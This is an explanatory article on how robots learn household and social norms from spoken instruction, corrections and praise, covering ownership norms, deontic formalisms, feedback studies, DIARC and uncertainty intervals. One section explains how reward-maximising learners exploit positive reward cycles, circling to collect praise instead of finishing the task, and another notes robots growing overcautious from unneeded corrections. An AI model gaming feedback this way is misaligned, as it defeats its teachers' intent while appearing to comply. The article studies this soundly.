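# How Robots Learn Norms from Human Corrections and Spoken Instruction

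## What does it mean for a robot to learn a norm by being told or corrected?

In robotics, norm learning is how a robot learns the norms of the people around it. A norm is a community or household rule that requires, allows or forbids an action in certain situations. Designers can build some norms into a robot before they ship it, but it has to learn the rest from the people it lives or works with. They may tell it a rule, stop it while it is breaking one, or just look annoyed. Roboticists and psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the mid-2010s. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have since changed which parts of it are hard.

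In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) describe a cleaning robot that reaches for a seemingly unused mug to take it to the sink. Someone in the room says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" Tan and colleagues identify three pieces of information in this remark, which a person would understand at once: the mug belongs to Casey (an ownership claim), the robot should not pick up this mug (an object-specific permission), and it should not do so because the mug belongs to Casey (a norm). Their system can take each of these as a separate kind of input. A robot that stored only the permission would leave the mug alone but still take away Casey's plate.

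If someone says "Don't" as a robot reaches for a mug, the word by itself is a command that applies only to that reach. The robot obeys it fully by stopping its arm. If the robot reaches for the mug again ten minutes later, it has not strictly disobeyed, but the household will probably think it has.

"That's Casey's" states a fact about the world, which can change while the norm stays the same. If Casey gives the mug away, the robot should update its record of who owns it and keep respecting other people's things. If the household decides to share all its crockery, the mug is still Casey's, but the norm no longer applies to it. A robot that learned only "never touch the blue mug" from the remark cannot make either adjustment.

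The robot also hasn't learned a motor skill. The remark about Casey doesn't improve its grip, as "Hold it by the handle" would. *NormGym*, a simulated test of norm learning (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also separates norms from ability. A forbidden move still works, and the penalty comes afterwards, so the learner can't discover the rules by finding out what it is unable to do.

Preferences are harder to tell from norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, distinguish the two by what people demand of one another. Many people put milk in their coffee but don't insist that others do, so this is a widespread preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, make a similar distinction based on who is bound: people think of norms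 as constraints shared by different agents in the same setting, while desires belong to each agent separately. In the mug scene, the speaker is evidently not Casey but someone defending Casey's claim, which is decent evidence of a household rule about other people's things. It isn't conclusive, since the speaker may only be passing on that Casey is fussy about this mug, and in a home of two or three people a robot may have little other evidence.

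### The form of a norm

Most of this literature writes norms in some version of one form: in context C, action A is required, allowed or forbidden for agent X. Two everyday norms look like this:

- When an object belongs to someone who has not lent it out (C), carrying it off (A) is forbidden for everyone except the owner (X).
- When a bedroom door is closed (C), knocking before going in (A) is required of everyone, the robot included (X).

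The part that says "required", "allowed" or "forbidden" is the deontic part; the word refers to what one must, may or must not do. Malle and colleagues write a norm as D(A, C), where D is a deontic operator that ties an action to a context. They let D take any value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed), because people distinguish between actions that are frowned upon and actions that are forbidden. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, expand the formula to

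N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, f is the force with which its members demand the behaviour, and P is prevalence, the extent to which they actually behave that way. Neither version has a separate slot for the agent, whose role counts as part of the context. Leaving the role out causes trouble. A system that watched a classroom without knowing who was the teacher would conclude that one person in it broke the rules all day, and a robot that watched Casey drink from the mug every morning could make the same mistake.

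A norm is context-specific if it holds in some situations but not others. To measure how common such norms are, the 2020 study showed 80 people pictures of places and asked either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers to each question for each of eight places. Of the resulting 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. These figures probably exaggerate the effect because the places were as different as a cave and a boardroom, but norms can also vary within a home, such as in a kitchen with and without guests or a hallway at noon and at midnight.

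Researchers have not settled whether a norm needs enforcement. Li and colleagues define norms as classifications of behaviour backed by observable sanctions, meaning visible negative responses to someone who broke the norm. But Malle and colleagues hold that a norm can exist even if the community has never needed to punish anyone for breaking it. The disagreement matters in practice for a robot that learns from corrections, because a rule that nobody in the house has ever broken produces no corrections to learn from, and the robot may well be the first to break it.

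### What a norm-competent robot has to do

Malle and colleagues start from people's abilities to represent, learn, activate, update and deploy norms, and ask what a machine would need for each.

To represent the mug norm, the robot must store it as a rule that records the action, the context and the force. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and penalties, could produce a robot that never touches Casey's mug but stores no such rule, because leaving the mug alone is simply the move that scores best. That move might equally reflect a desire, a habit or a convenient way of swinging the arm. Because such a robot stores no norms, it also can't detect conflicts between them.

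Activation means calling up the relevant norms at the right moment. People do this using cues such as the room, the time of day, the kind of event, and who is present and in what role. A robot could classify the whole situation and then load the norms that go with it, or it could respond to single features, such as somebody else's phone on the table. Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave open which of these humans do. For the mug, a single feature may be enough if the robot can tell whose mug it is.

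The robot then has to act on the norms it has learned. A requirement gives it a new goal, a permission lets it keep its current goal, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal if any step towards that goal, or any result of it, is forbidden. Checking every step of every plan against every prohibition would soon take too much computation. One suggestion is to plan mainly from the requirements of the present context, which are fewer, and to ask a person when a goal is not among them. Norms can also conflict, as when the robot must clear the table before dinner and Casey's half-finished jigsaw is on it. The robot should then break the norm that is less strongly demanded, so it needs a way to measure the strength of each demand.

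Justifying an action depends on the same explicit record, though it is not a separate item on their list. A robot without that record cannot express what it has learned, and the 2019 paper treats explaining how a conflict should be resolved as critical when a robot's behaviour surprises someone. Malle and Scheutz similarly argue in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* that an agent needs words for norms in order to represent them, judge by them and talk about them. A simple justification would be "I left it there because it's Casey's."

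Malle, Rosen and colleagues doubt that writing down all the norms in advance is manageable, because norms vary between communities, change over time, and have many exceptions. They give the example of a robot that assists nurses. "Be quiet in a patient's room" is a sensible rule for it, but the robot should still speak to answer a patient's question or to announce itself when it brings medication. Even a robot that has been given the rule "if C, then A" must still recognise C in, say, a real kitchen and choose a suitable form of A.

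They are equally wary of a robot that learns everything on the job. People don't want a robot to experiment on a family to find out what upsets them, and it would learn few prohibitions by watching well-behaved people, because obeying a prohibition usually involves no visible action. So they recommend a hybrid in which designers assemble a starting set of norms from surveys, interviews and training manuals, and people then refine it through feedback, at first in text or virtual reality, where mistakes are harmless. As of 2020, this proposal had not been fully tested.

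### What large models know already

That proposal dates from before language models could give useful advice on manners, and the starting set now looks much easier to produce. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, which 555 Americans had rated for appropriateness from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 was asked to predict the average rating of each combination, and its predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 98.7% of the participants, and GPT-5 was more accurate than 97.8%.

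The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they had to guess the average rating while each person gave their own. The models also made some odd errors, such as GPT-4.5's estimate of about 3 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which Americans rated at nearly 8. Still, this evidence suggests that a robot running on such a model starts with knowledge of most common American manners, though it may not act on that knowledge. In simulated everyday scenes, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that models complied with unstated norms 24.7% of the time and with the same norms 63.8% of the time once they were stated.

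A language model's training text already covers the norm of leaving other people's belongings alone, but not whose mug this is. For a robot that uses such a model, the fact of ownership may therefore be the larger part of what Casey's remark teaches. The general norm can also be wrong for a particular household. In a flat where everyone shares the crockery except for one mug with sentimental value, a robot following the general norm would keep asking for permission to wash dishes when it didn't need to.

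The norms a robot still has to learn, then, are local, personal or recent. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reading the Room* that norms differ too much between groups, and change too quickly, for knowledge from training to keep up. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robots in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, where they argue that neither programming nor training in advance will fit a robot to the needs and values of its particular users. Li and colleagues give the example of a new employee in a care home, who has to learn the unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing the residents, when the television channel may change and how people line up for snacks.

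Their NormGym experiment imitates this position with a newcomer to a small simulated community. The community follows one hidden norm, chosen arbitrarily so that no model could know it beforehand. The newcomer has 200 steps to infer the norm from how the others move and from a red X that marks every violation. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to infer the norm, it later finished its task without a violation in 44.0% of test episodes, compared with 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. The best model in the study, Claude Opus 5, reached 55.3% by inference. A robot in a real kitchen could guess many of the rules, unlike a model in this grid world, but its violations would not be marked. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that telling a robot the norm is well worth the effort.

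### The channels of teaching

People can get a norm across to a robot in several ways, which overlap:

- Instruction: someone tells the robot in words what to do or what the rule is, before or after it acts. "Shoes stay off the table."
- Correction: any response that stops, changes or criticises something the robot did or was about to do. "Don't, that's Casey's" is one, and so is taking the mug out of its gripper.
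- Rebuke: a correction that expresses disapproval without stating the rule. "Don't do that."
- Evaluative feedback: a judgement on what the robot did, with no indication of what it should have done. "Good", "bad", or two stars out of five.
- Implicit signal: a reaction that nobody meant as teaching. Casey looks up and frowns as the arm moves towards the mug.

Baraka and colleagues use "correction" more narrowly, for feedback that also points to a better action, and they add demonstrations and rankings of several attempts to the list. They note that evaluations take the teacher little effort but often give the robot too little guidance, while a correction in their sense requires the teacher to see what went wrong and put it into words. An ordinary sentence can combine several of these kinds of input, as the remark about Casey does.

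Corrections also differ in which part of a norm they change. In the teaching game that Malle and colleagues designed for their nurse's assistant, "No, we aren't in the patient room" corrects the context, "Here, you also have to…" adds an action, and "It's more important to…" adjusts the norm's force. A robot that mistakes one kind of correction for another will change the wrong part of the norm. For example, if it interprets "not now" as a weaker "no", it will vacuum less often but still vacuum during the baby's nap.

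Stating a norm outright may be the most informative way to teach it, but according to the 2019 analysis, signs and spoken statements of norms are rare in ordinary life. Praise for following norms, such as standing in line, is also rare. Disapproval is more common, but Wynn and colleagues point out that it usually takes the form of silence, avoidance or exclusion, which leaves the offender to work out which rule was at stake. Without the last two words of the remark in the kitchen, the robot would hear only "Don't!" and could not tell whether the mug was Casey's, hot or full, or whether the dishwasher was broken.

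## How do people teach norms to robots when left to choose?

Researchers have mostly built robots that accept only one kind of teaching, either instructions or scores, so the teacher has to adapt to the robot. Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle let the teachers choose in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023). Their participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The robot proposed actions, and the participant could either instruct it or evaluate its proposal. Suppose the robot proposes to go straight into a patient's room. The participant can tell it to knock, or just mark the proposal as bad.

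Most participants (89.5%) used both methods. That figure alone proves little, since someone given two buttons will probably try both. The better evidence is that people switched between them depending on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made. A related conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023), reports that the choice also depended on the teacher's emerging trust in the robot.

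A robot may therefore be able to learn from the teacher's choice of method. A teacher who switches from explaining to grading may have decided that the robot knows roughly what to do. A robot that accepts only scores never gets this information, and its teacher has to grade it even at the start, when it needs instruction.

People may also prefer to teach prescriptions (what to do) over prohibitions (what not to do). In the eight-place survey by Malle and colleagues, people listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per place, and the researchers expect teachers to show the same bias. If so, a robot that waits for people to volunteer norms will learn many prohibitions only when it breaks them.

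### Praise as a message

A score is harder for a robot to interpret than an instruction. Reinforcement learning usually treats a score as a reward whose total the robot should maximise, but it could also mean that the last action was right or wrong. Both interpretations lead to the same behaviour if the robot has only one action to learn, such as pressing a particular lever. They can lead to different behaviour when it has to learn a sequence of actions.

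Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used this difference to find out which reading human teachers have in mind. Their participants trained a virtual dog on a lawn divided into a three-by-three grid. The dog should go from the bottom left corner to the house in the top right corner by moving up twice and then right twice, keeping out of the garden that fills the four squares at the bottom right.

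Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. A dog that follows the path earns 4 points, and then the lesson is over. But it could also turn off just before the door:

- up, up and right along the path: +3
- down and down through the garden: −2
- left, out of the garden and back to the start: +1

The dog is now 2 points ahead and back where it began. Three rounds earn it 6 points, which is more than it gets for going home. It can keep circling for as long as the lesson lasts. Circling is still the better choice if the dog is somewhat impatient. If each step of delay reduces a point's value by a tenth, circling endlessly is worth about 4.1 points and walking straight home about 3.4.

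The general name for this is a positive reward cycle. A loop with feedback f₀, f₁, …, fₙ pays if

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿfₙ > 0

where γ is the learner's discount rate, nine tenths in the example. Every piece of feedback here was accurate. The dog went wrong by adding it up.

A learner that reads feedback as a message does something else. It considers many possible policies, each of which specifies a move for every square, and asks how well each one explains the teacher's reactions:

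P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, h is the history so far, and fᵢ is the feedback on action aᵢ in situation sᵢ. Praise for the first step is evidence against every policy in which that step is wrong. This learner has no reason to go back and repeat the step, because doing so earns no points.

Human teachers often produce these loops. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. Thirty-six of them created at least one loop that gave the dog a net reward, even when scored by their own judgments of which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would find worthwhile. The six-step loop above yielded an average of +1.20. Relabelling the scale as purely physical (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) or purely verbal made no detectable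 difference.

There is some support for the objection that a sensible trainer starts with generous rewards and withdraws them later. When people taught a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, the loop's value fell, and after seven perfect days it was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But these teachers were still rewarding correct steps along the way. In three further experiments with 180 participants each, the learners responded to the feedback they got. People could teach the whole task to learners that treated feedback as a message. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but mostly didn't finish, and their teachers did not cut back the praise that was keeping them there. The same thing happened when the pupil was a virtual four-year-old who had to keep off a white carpet. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse people were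 at training it.

This is strong evidence about how people teach, though nobody in these studies taught a real dog, child or robot. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, a later set of experiments, similarly found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message.

Fifteen of the 39 people in the first experiment marked each move as correct or incorrect, roughly as the message theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path square, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither hypothesis predicted this second pattern, which is probably the most interesting result for norms. These 16 people seem to have been marking what was allowed, not what was best. People who teach norms often do the same. For example, "good" may mean that the hallway is an acceptable place to vacuum,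 not that the robot should vacuum it now. A robot that takes every "good" to mean "this was the right move" would misread such a teacher.

People also praise a learner less as it improves. COACH, a training method by MacGlashan and colleagues, builds on the finding that people judge an action relative to what the learner usually does. A robot that knocks for the first time on Monday may get warm praise, but by Friday nobody will mention it. The robot would be wrong to conclude from this silence that the norm had lapsed.

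Malle and colleagues propose another safeguard in their design for a norm-competent robot. The robot receives a penalty for breaking a norm but no reward for keeping one. At any moment it is complying with countless prohibitions, such as those against crashing into things, so rewarding compliance could let it collect unlimited reward.

### Combining instructions and evaluations

If people both instruct and evaluate, a robot needs some way to learn from the two together. Earlier systems such as IRL-TAMER took them in a fixed order, with demonstrations first and scores afterwards for fine-tuning. Rosen, Hsiung, Chi and Malle instead let the teacher use either at any time, and feed both into one estimate of a reward function. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) describe the algorithm in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*. The robot moves around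 a grid of coloured cells, where one colour marks the goal and others are forbidden. It learns as follows:

1. The robot keeps a number for each colour, which is its current estimate of how good or bad it is to enter a cell of that colour. These numbers are the weights w of its reward function.
2. It uses them to plan. For each cell s and move a, it calculates the value of the move, including what is likely to follow, and converts these values into probabilities π(a | s; w). Better moves get higher probabilities.
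3. It makes a move, and the teacher either names the move it should have made or gives a score f to the one it did make.
4. After an instruction, the robot adjusts w to make the instructed move more probable. It stores past instructions and fits them together, by maximising the product of π(a | s; w) over all the moves that the teacher has named.
5. After an evaluation, it adjusts w to reduce −f × log π(a | s; w). A positive score makes the move it just took more probable and a negative score makes it less so, with larger scores causing larger changes.
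6. It plans again with the new weights.

The robot uses the teacher's scores as evidence about what the weights should be and never adds them to its own reward, so it can't gain reward by going in circles to be praised. It can still make a related mistake if it infers from the praise that path cells are good in themselves, because it then has a reason to stay on them. Ho and colleagues saw a mild version of this in a learner that treated feedback as messages and assumed some squares were rewarding. It learned more slowly than one without that assumption, because it first had to learn that the path was only a way to the house.

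Hsiung and colleagues tested their algorithm with simulated teachers on a grid of 50 cells with five colours. They started the trained robot from every cell and counted how many forbidden cells it entered and how often it reached the goal.

The robots' behaviour depended heavily on how the teacher evaluated their moves. One simulated teacher judged each move by its long-term consequences, assuming the robot would keep behaving as it currently did. Under this teacher, robots that planned far ahead reached the goal but broke many norms, while those that planned only a short way ahead broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Another teacher judged only the latest move, assumed perfect behaviour from then on, and added a penalty for any immediate violation. Robots that planned far ahead under this teacher reached the goal and rarely entered a forbidden cell. The researchers attribute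 this to the robot treating each score as feedback on its latest move, which is how this teacher intended it.

Combining instruction with evaluation also worked well. More instruction tended to mean fewer violations, and more evaluation tended to mean reaching the goal more often. A teacher who instructed 70% of the time and evaluated 30% gave the best compromise, but the exact proportions had only a modest effect.

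I would not design a robot around the 70% figure, since no humans took part. The simulated teachers knew the best move in every cell and chose between the two methods at random. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that real people might do better because they choose their method for a reason. But people might also do worse if they praise whatever is permissible, as many of the dog trainers did. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that combining several types of feedback can bring in the biases of each. The norm tested, a forbidden colour, was also very simple, with no exceptions for guests or emergencies.

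The four researchers' follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let teachers say which rooms were acceptable to go through, not only how to move within each one. With this feedback, the robot learned faster and performed better.

One would expect this, because there are far fewer rooms than moves to judge. A house with six rooms of 20 cells each, and four possible moves per cell, has 480 moves but only six rooms. Room-level feedback is also less ambiguous. If someone says "bad" as the robot turns left in the bedroom, the robot can't tell whether the problem is the turn or the bedroom, and it may try turning right. Saying "not the bedroom" makes clear that the problem is the room. But feedback on a whole room is crude, and the robot may then stay out of the bedroom even when someone in bed wants a glass of water.

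### When people step in

So far the teacher has responded to every move. At home, people will more often let the robot work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Systems that learn from such interruptions usually assume that people can tell when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they step in only then.

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could grab and redirect the arm at any time. The competent robot was heading for the right hole in 75% of its attempts, and the incompetent one in 25%. The researchers also varied the legibility of the motion, meaning how early an onlooker could tell where the arm was going. Participants believed the robot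 was learning from them, but it followed a script.

People interrupted the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and give it more time. When the motion was legible, they stepped in with 16% of the competent robot's path still to go, compared with 4% for the incompetent robot. The gap was similar when the arm took the shortest route, but the study reports no such gap when its early movements were misleading. People also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and so react to any sign of a lapse, but give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

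The paper is less clear about how often people let real failures pass. It reports that they did not correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's, and that failures made up 4.1% and 7.1% of the attempts they left alone. These numbers cannot all be right. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those, there would be about five uncorrected failures and at most 16 uncorrected successes, so failures would make up roughly a quarter of the attempts left alone, not 4.1%.

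The numbers fit if the two labels were accidentally swapped. In that case, people would have overlooked slightly more of the competent robot's failures (7.1% against 4.1%), as the researchers had originally predicted. The swap would also reverse their advice to put less trust in a lack of corrections when the robot is competent. A lack of correction would be a worse guide for the incompetent robot, because many more of its attempts were bad. The results on early and unnecessary corrections don't depend on these labels.

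A robot that has become good at its job is therefore likely to be interrupted more often when it has made no real mistake. If it learns a norm from each interruption, it will become increasingly overcautious. This extrapolates from task errors, such as putting a red square in a blue hole, to norms, which people may enforce more or less strictly.

The timing of a correction can also help the robot work out what the person wants. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same kind of task. They trained a model to predict when a person would intervene, given the robot's movement and the person's goal. They then used the model to infer the goal from the timing. For each place where the shape might belong, they estimated how likely it was that someone who wanted it there would have grabbed the arm at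 that moment.

Combining the timing of a correction with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone. The robot could start to guess what the person wanted before they had finished correcting it. But the benefit disappeared when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, or when the robot already knew where the person had let go, because by then the arm's position revealed the goal.

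Unlike a physical correction, a spoken "don't" has no direction or end point, so its timing might matter more. If it comes as the gripper closes on Casey's mug, the person probably objects to the robot touching the mug, whereas if it comes as the robot turns towards the sink with the mug, they may object to washing it. However, none of these studies tested spoken rebukes, and many of the physical corrections came very late. Someone who stops the robot at the sink may have objected from the start and taken a few seconds to react.

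### Silence is not approval

Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as an endorsement. The evidence on late and missed corrections shows why this is risky, and a short calculation shows how much silence is worth. Let p be the robot's prior probability that an action is acceptable, and q the probability that somebody would object if it were not. If people never object to acceptable actions, then after a silence

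P(acceptable | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose the robot starts out 80% confident that it may move the papers on the desk. If an attentive owner is watching and would object to a forbidden move 95% of the time, silence raises the robot's confidence to about 99%. If the owner is on the phone and would object only 30% of the time, silence raises its confidence to 85%. If nobody is home, its confidence stays at 80%, however many times it moves the papers.

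Participants in the shape-sorting study were close to the attentive owner. They stood next to the arm with nothing else to do and believed they would earn more if the robot succeeded, yet they still let some failures pass. People at home will be busier, and may tolerate a small breach of manners because interrupting isn't worth the trouble. A robot that treats each of these silences as approval will become more confident in habits that people were too busy or too polite to mention. To avoid this, it needs to track who was present and whether they were likely to have noticed, and give silence little weight when either is uncertain.

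## How can a robot obey a rule after hearing it once?

A robot has much less to infer when someone states the rule. A person who hears "shoes stay off the table" can follow it from then on, whatever they are doing. For a robot to do the same, its speech recogniser, parser, cameras and planner must all connect the sentence to the same shoes and the same table. A cognitive robotic architecture is software that joins such components so that each can use information from the others. DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect Reflection Cognition), an architecture from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University, can learn from a single spoken sentence.

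### One sentence through DIARC

In *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017) told a robot, "Pick up the knife by the handle." The robot did not know the word "handle". DIARC dealt with the sentence like this:

1. The speech recogniser compared the sounds with its stored words and found nothing close to "handle". It saved the recording as a new word, labelled UT1 for "unknown token 1", and passed on "Pick up the knife by the UT1".
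2. The parser had no entry for UT1, but "the" needs a noun after it, so it classed UT1 as a noun. The sentence became pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife)), meaning that the robot should pick up the knife by its UT1.
3. The robot said "OK", and the action component asked the vision system for a place to grip on that part. The vision system couldn't search for a UT1, so the action failed.
4. The failure prompted a question: "But what is a handle?" The robot could not pronounce its new word, so it played back the person's own recording.
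5. The person answered, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." The recogniser matched the word to UT1, and the robot stored the fact looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)).
6. This new fact went to the vision system, which could already find knives, orange things and parts of objects. It chained these abilities into a search for the handle.
7. When the person repeated the instruction, the search succeeded and the robot gripped the knife by the handle.

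None of this required retraining. Each component added an entry without changing its old ones, so the robot can send the new entries to other robots running DIARC, which can use them without being taught them separately. Scheutz and colleagues leave open what happens if an entry contradicts something the receiving robot already knows.

They report that the robot succeeded almost every time after the lesson. But they demonstrated only this lesson and one other, in which a robot learned to squat. They argue that testing a random sample of sentences would be as pointless as testing a correct multiplication algorithm on a few problems. That argument is fair for the robot's logic but not for its microphone and camera, and they accept that a learned skill is only as robust as the detectors it relies on. The lesson is also narrower than it sounds, because many knives have no orange part.

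The laboratory continued this work in *Sous Chef?* (Scheutz, Wyss and Peterson, 2025), which describes a team of robots that people teach through dialogue to assemble fast food. The robots can do each task as soon as they have learned it.

### From a word to a norm

The 2017 work taught robots about objects and actions, not norms. A robot that knows what a handle is can grip one without knowing whether it should. To learn "shoes stay off the table" as a norm, it must also store a deontic operator (here, "forbidden") and any context in which the norm applies, such as mealtimes, and check the norm before every action.

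It needs an operator that marks something as forbidden or required. Without one, shoes on the table could just as well be a goal. It needs a place for the context, in case the rule holds only at mealtimes. And it needs to check the norm before every action. A skill can sit unused until somebody asks for it, but a prohibition has to work when nobody is thinking about it. (A bare "don't do that" gives the robot nothing to put in these slots, so it would first have to infer the rule.)

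DIARC already had a version of the check by 2016, when *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* described a kitchen robot that is asked, "Can you bring me something to cut a tomato?" The robot breaks the request into finding, picking up and bringing an object, and consults stored rules, some of them social, as it works out the steps. By 2020, according to *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, DIARC could learn both rules and actions from one instruction, and its goal manager did the moral reasoning. DIARC can also refuse an instruction and explain why, as Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams describe in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*.

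One could try to store a norm inside the skill it affects. DIARC keeps its skills as action scripts, which are lists of steps with conditions that must hold before, during and after the action. In *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues let people edit these scripts by voice. When their robot held out a knife beyond the instructor's reach, he told the robot to replace "move the knife forward" with "move the knife toward me", and the change took effect at once. The researchers also made nine random changes to each of 50 random scripts, and all 450 results matched the same edits done by hand.

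This works well for recipes but less well for prohibitions. Someone would have to add the shoe rule to every script that could end with shoes on the table, including scripts the robot hasn't learned yet. Also, if an edit changes a script's preconditions or effects, the system keeps the original as well. A household can therefore teach the robot to make vegan pancakes and still have the ordinary kind, but if the edit was a prohibition, the robot would still have an unrestricted version of the skill. It is safer to store the norm separately and check every proposed step against it.

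### One rule, two tasks

Suppose the robot stores the shoe rule as

forbidden: on(x, y), where x is a shoe and y is a table

and then gets two jobs.

| Step | Vacuum the hall | Polish the shoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up the shoes | Fetch the shoes |
| 2 | **Put them on the table** | **Put them on the table** |
| 3 | Vacuum the floor | Brush on the polish |
| 4 | Put the shoes back | Put the shoes back |

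Before each step, the robot compares the step's expected result with the forbidden one. Step 2 would make on(shoes, table) true in both jobs, so the robot doesn't take it. Its planner looks for another place to put the shoes, such as a bench when vacuuming or a newspaper on the floor when polishing. If there isn't one, the robot says so. The person who taught the rule never mentioned either job, but the rule applies to both because their scripts describe results in the same vocabulary as the rule.

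The check can only catch results that the robot foresees. If the robot lifts a sports bag onto the table, the script predicts on(bag, table) but nothing about the shoes inside. If the camera fails to recognise one pair of shoes in twenty, the robot will put that pair on the table even though the rule in its memory is correct.

A single instruction is usually hard to insert into a trained policy, which is often a neural network. Frasca and colleagues give two reasons. Skills in a network share weights, so a change that fixes one skill may damage another. And if a reinforcement learner keeps its old reward function, further training may restore the action that someone just corrected. They conclude that the robot would probably have to relearn all its skills with the change included. Penalising the robot for using the table while polishing wouldn't necessarily affect how it clears the hall.

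Updating a policy makes sense for some corrections. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system that changes a robot's neural policy in response to remarks such as "You should move closer to the cup." That remark concerns how the robot moves, which is hard to express as a rule about cups.

A robot can also combine a trained policy with an explicit rule. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), the policy proposes several short sequences of movements, and a second model predicts which facts each sequence would make true. A controller then picks the sequence that best fits a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always", "never" and "until". The robot can follow the rule straight away, even though the policy wasn't trained on it, and doesn't need to know which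 area to avoid until it gets the instruction.

### How sure should the robot be?

One sentence is weak evidence for a norm, because the robot may have misheard or the speaker may have been joking. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, therefore use Dempster-Shafer theory to attach an interval [α, β] to each norm. The lower number, α, is the support for the norm, and the upper number, β, is 1 minus the support against it. The gap between them measures how much the robot doesn't know about whether the norm holds.

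A single probability would hide this gap. A robot might give a norm a probability of 0.5 because it has heard nothing about it, or because it has heard fifty people for it and fifty against. Its interval would be [0, 1] in the first case and close to [0.5, 0.5] in the second. In the paper's library example, the duty to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], and the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6].

Each new piece of evidence moves both ends of the interval:

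α_new = p₁ × α_old + p₂ × α_evidence

β_new = p₁ × β_old + p₂ × β_evidence

Here p₁ is the weight of what the robot already believed, p₂ is the weight of the new evidence, and the two add up to 1. Suppose p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.4. A clear statement for the norm counts as [1, 1] and a clear statement against it as [0, 0]. A robot learning whether a library forbids talking might then go through these stages:

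| What the robot has learned | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | [0, 1] | 1 |
| A librarian says talking is forbidden | [0.40, 1] | 0.60 |
| A sign says the same | [0.64, 1] | 0.36 |
| A visitor says talking is fine | [0.38, 0.60] | 0.22 |

The visitor lowers the robot's confidence in the ban but also narrows the interval, because the robot now has more evidence. Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm learned from people's yes-or-no judgements about what one may do in pictured places. They did not test it on spoken instructions, but they mention this as a possible extension.

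Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, applied the same theory to sentences. Their program, built at Northwestern University on an architecture called Companion, stores a behaviour's evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) separately from its prevalence (from "never" to "continuously"). "You should not eat on the bus" affects the evaluation, and "People never eat on the bus" affects the prevalence. The two must be kept separate because a behaviour such as cheating can be common and still wrong. A robot that confused them might conclude that it ought to leave dirty plates in the sink because everyone else in the home does.

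The program uses the verb to identify the kind of norm. "Should" and "must" signal an obligation, "can" and "may" an option, and "do not" a prohibition. It also treats a plain command as an obligation. This works for "Walk in the hallway", one of the training sentences, but it would wrongly turn a one-time request like "Open the window" into a lasting duty.

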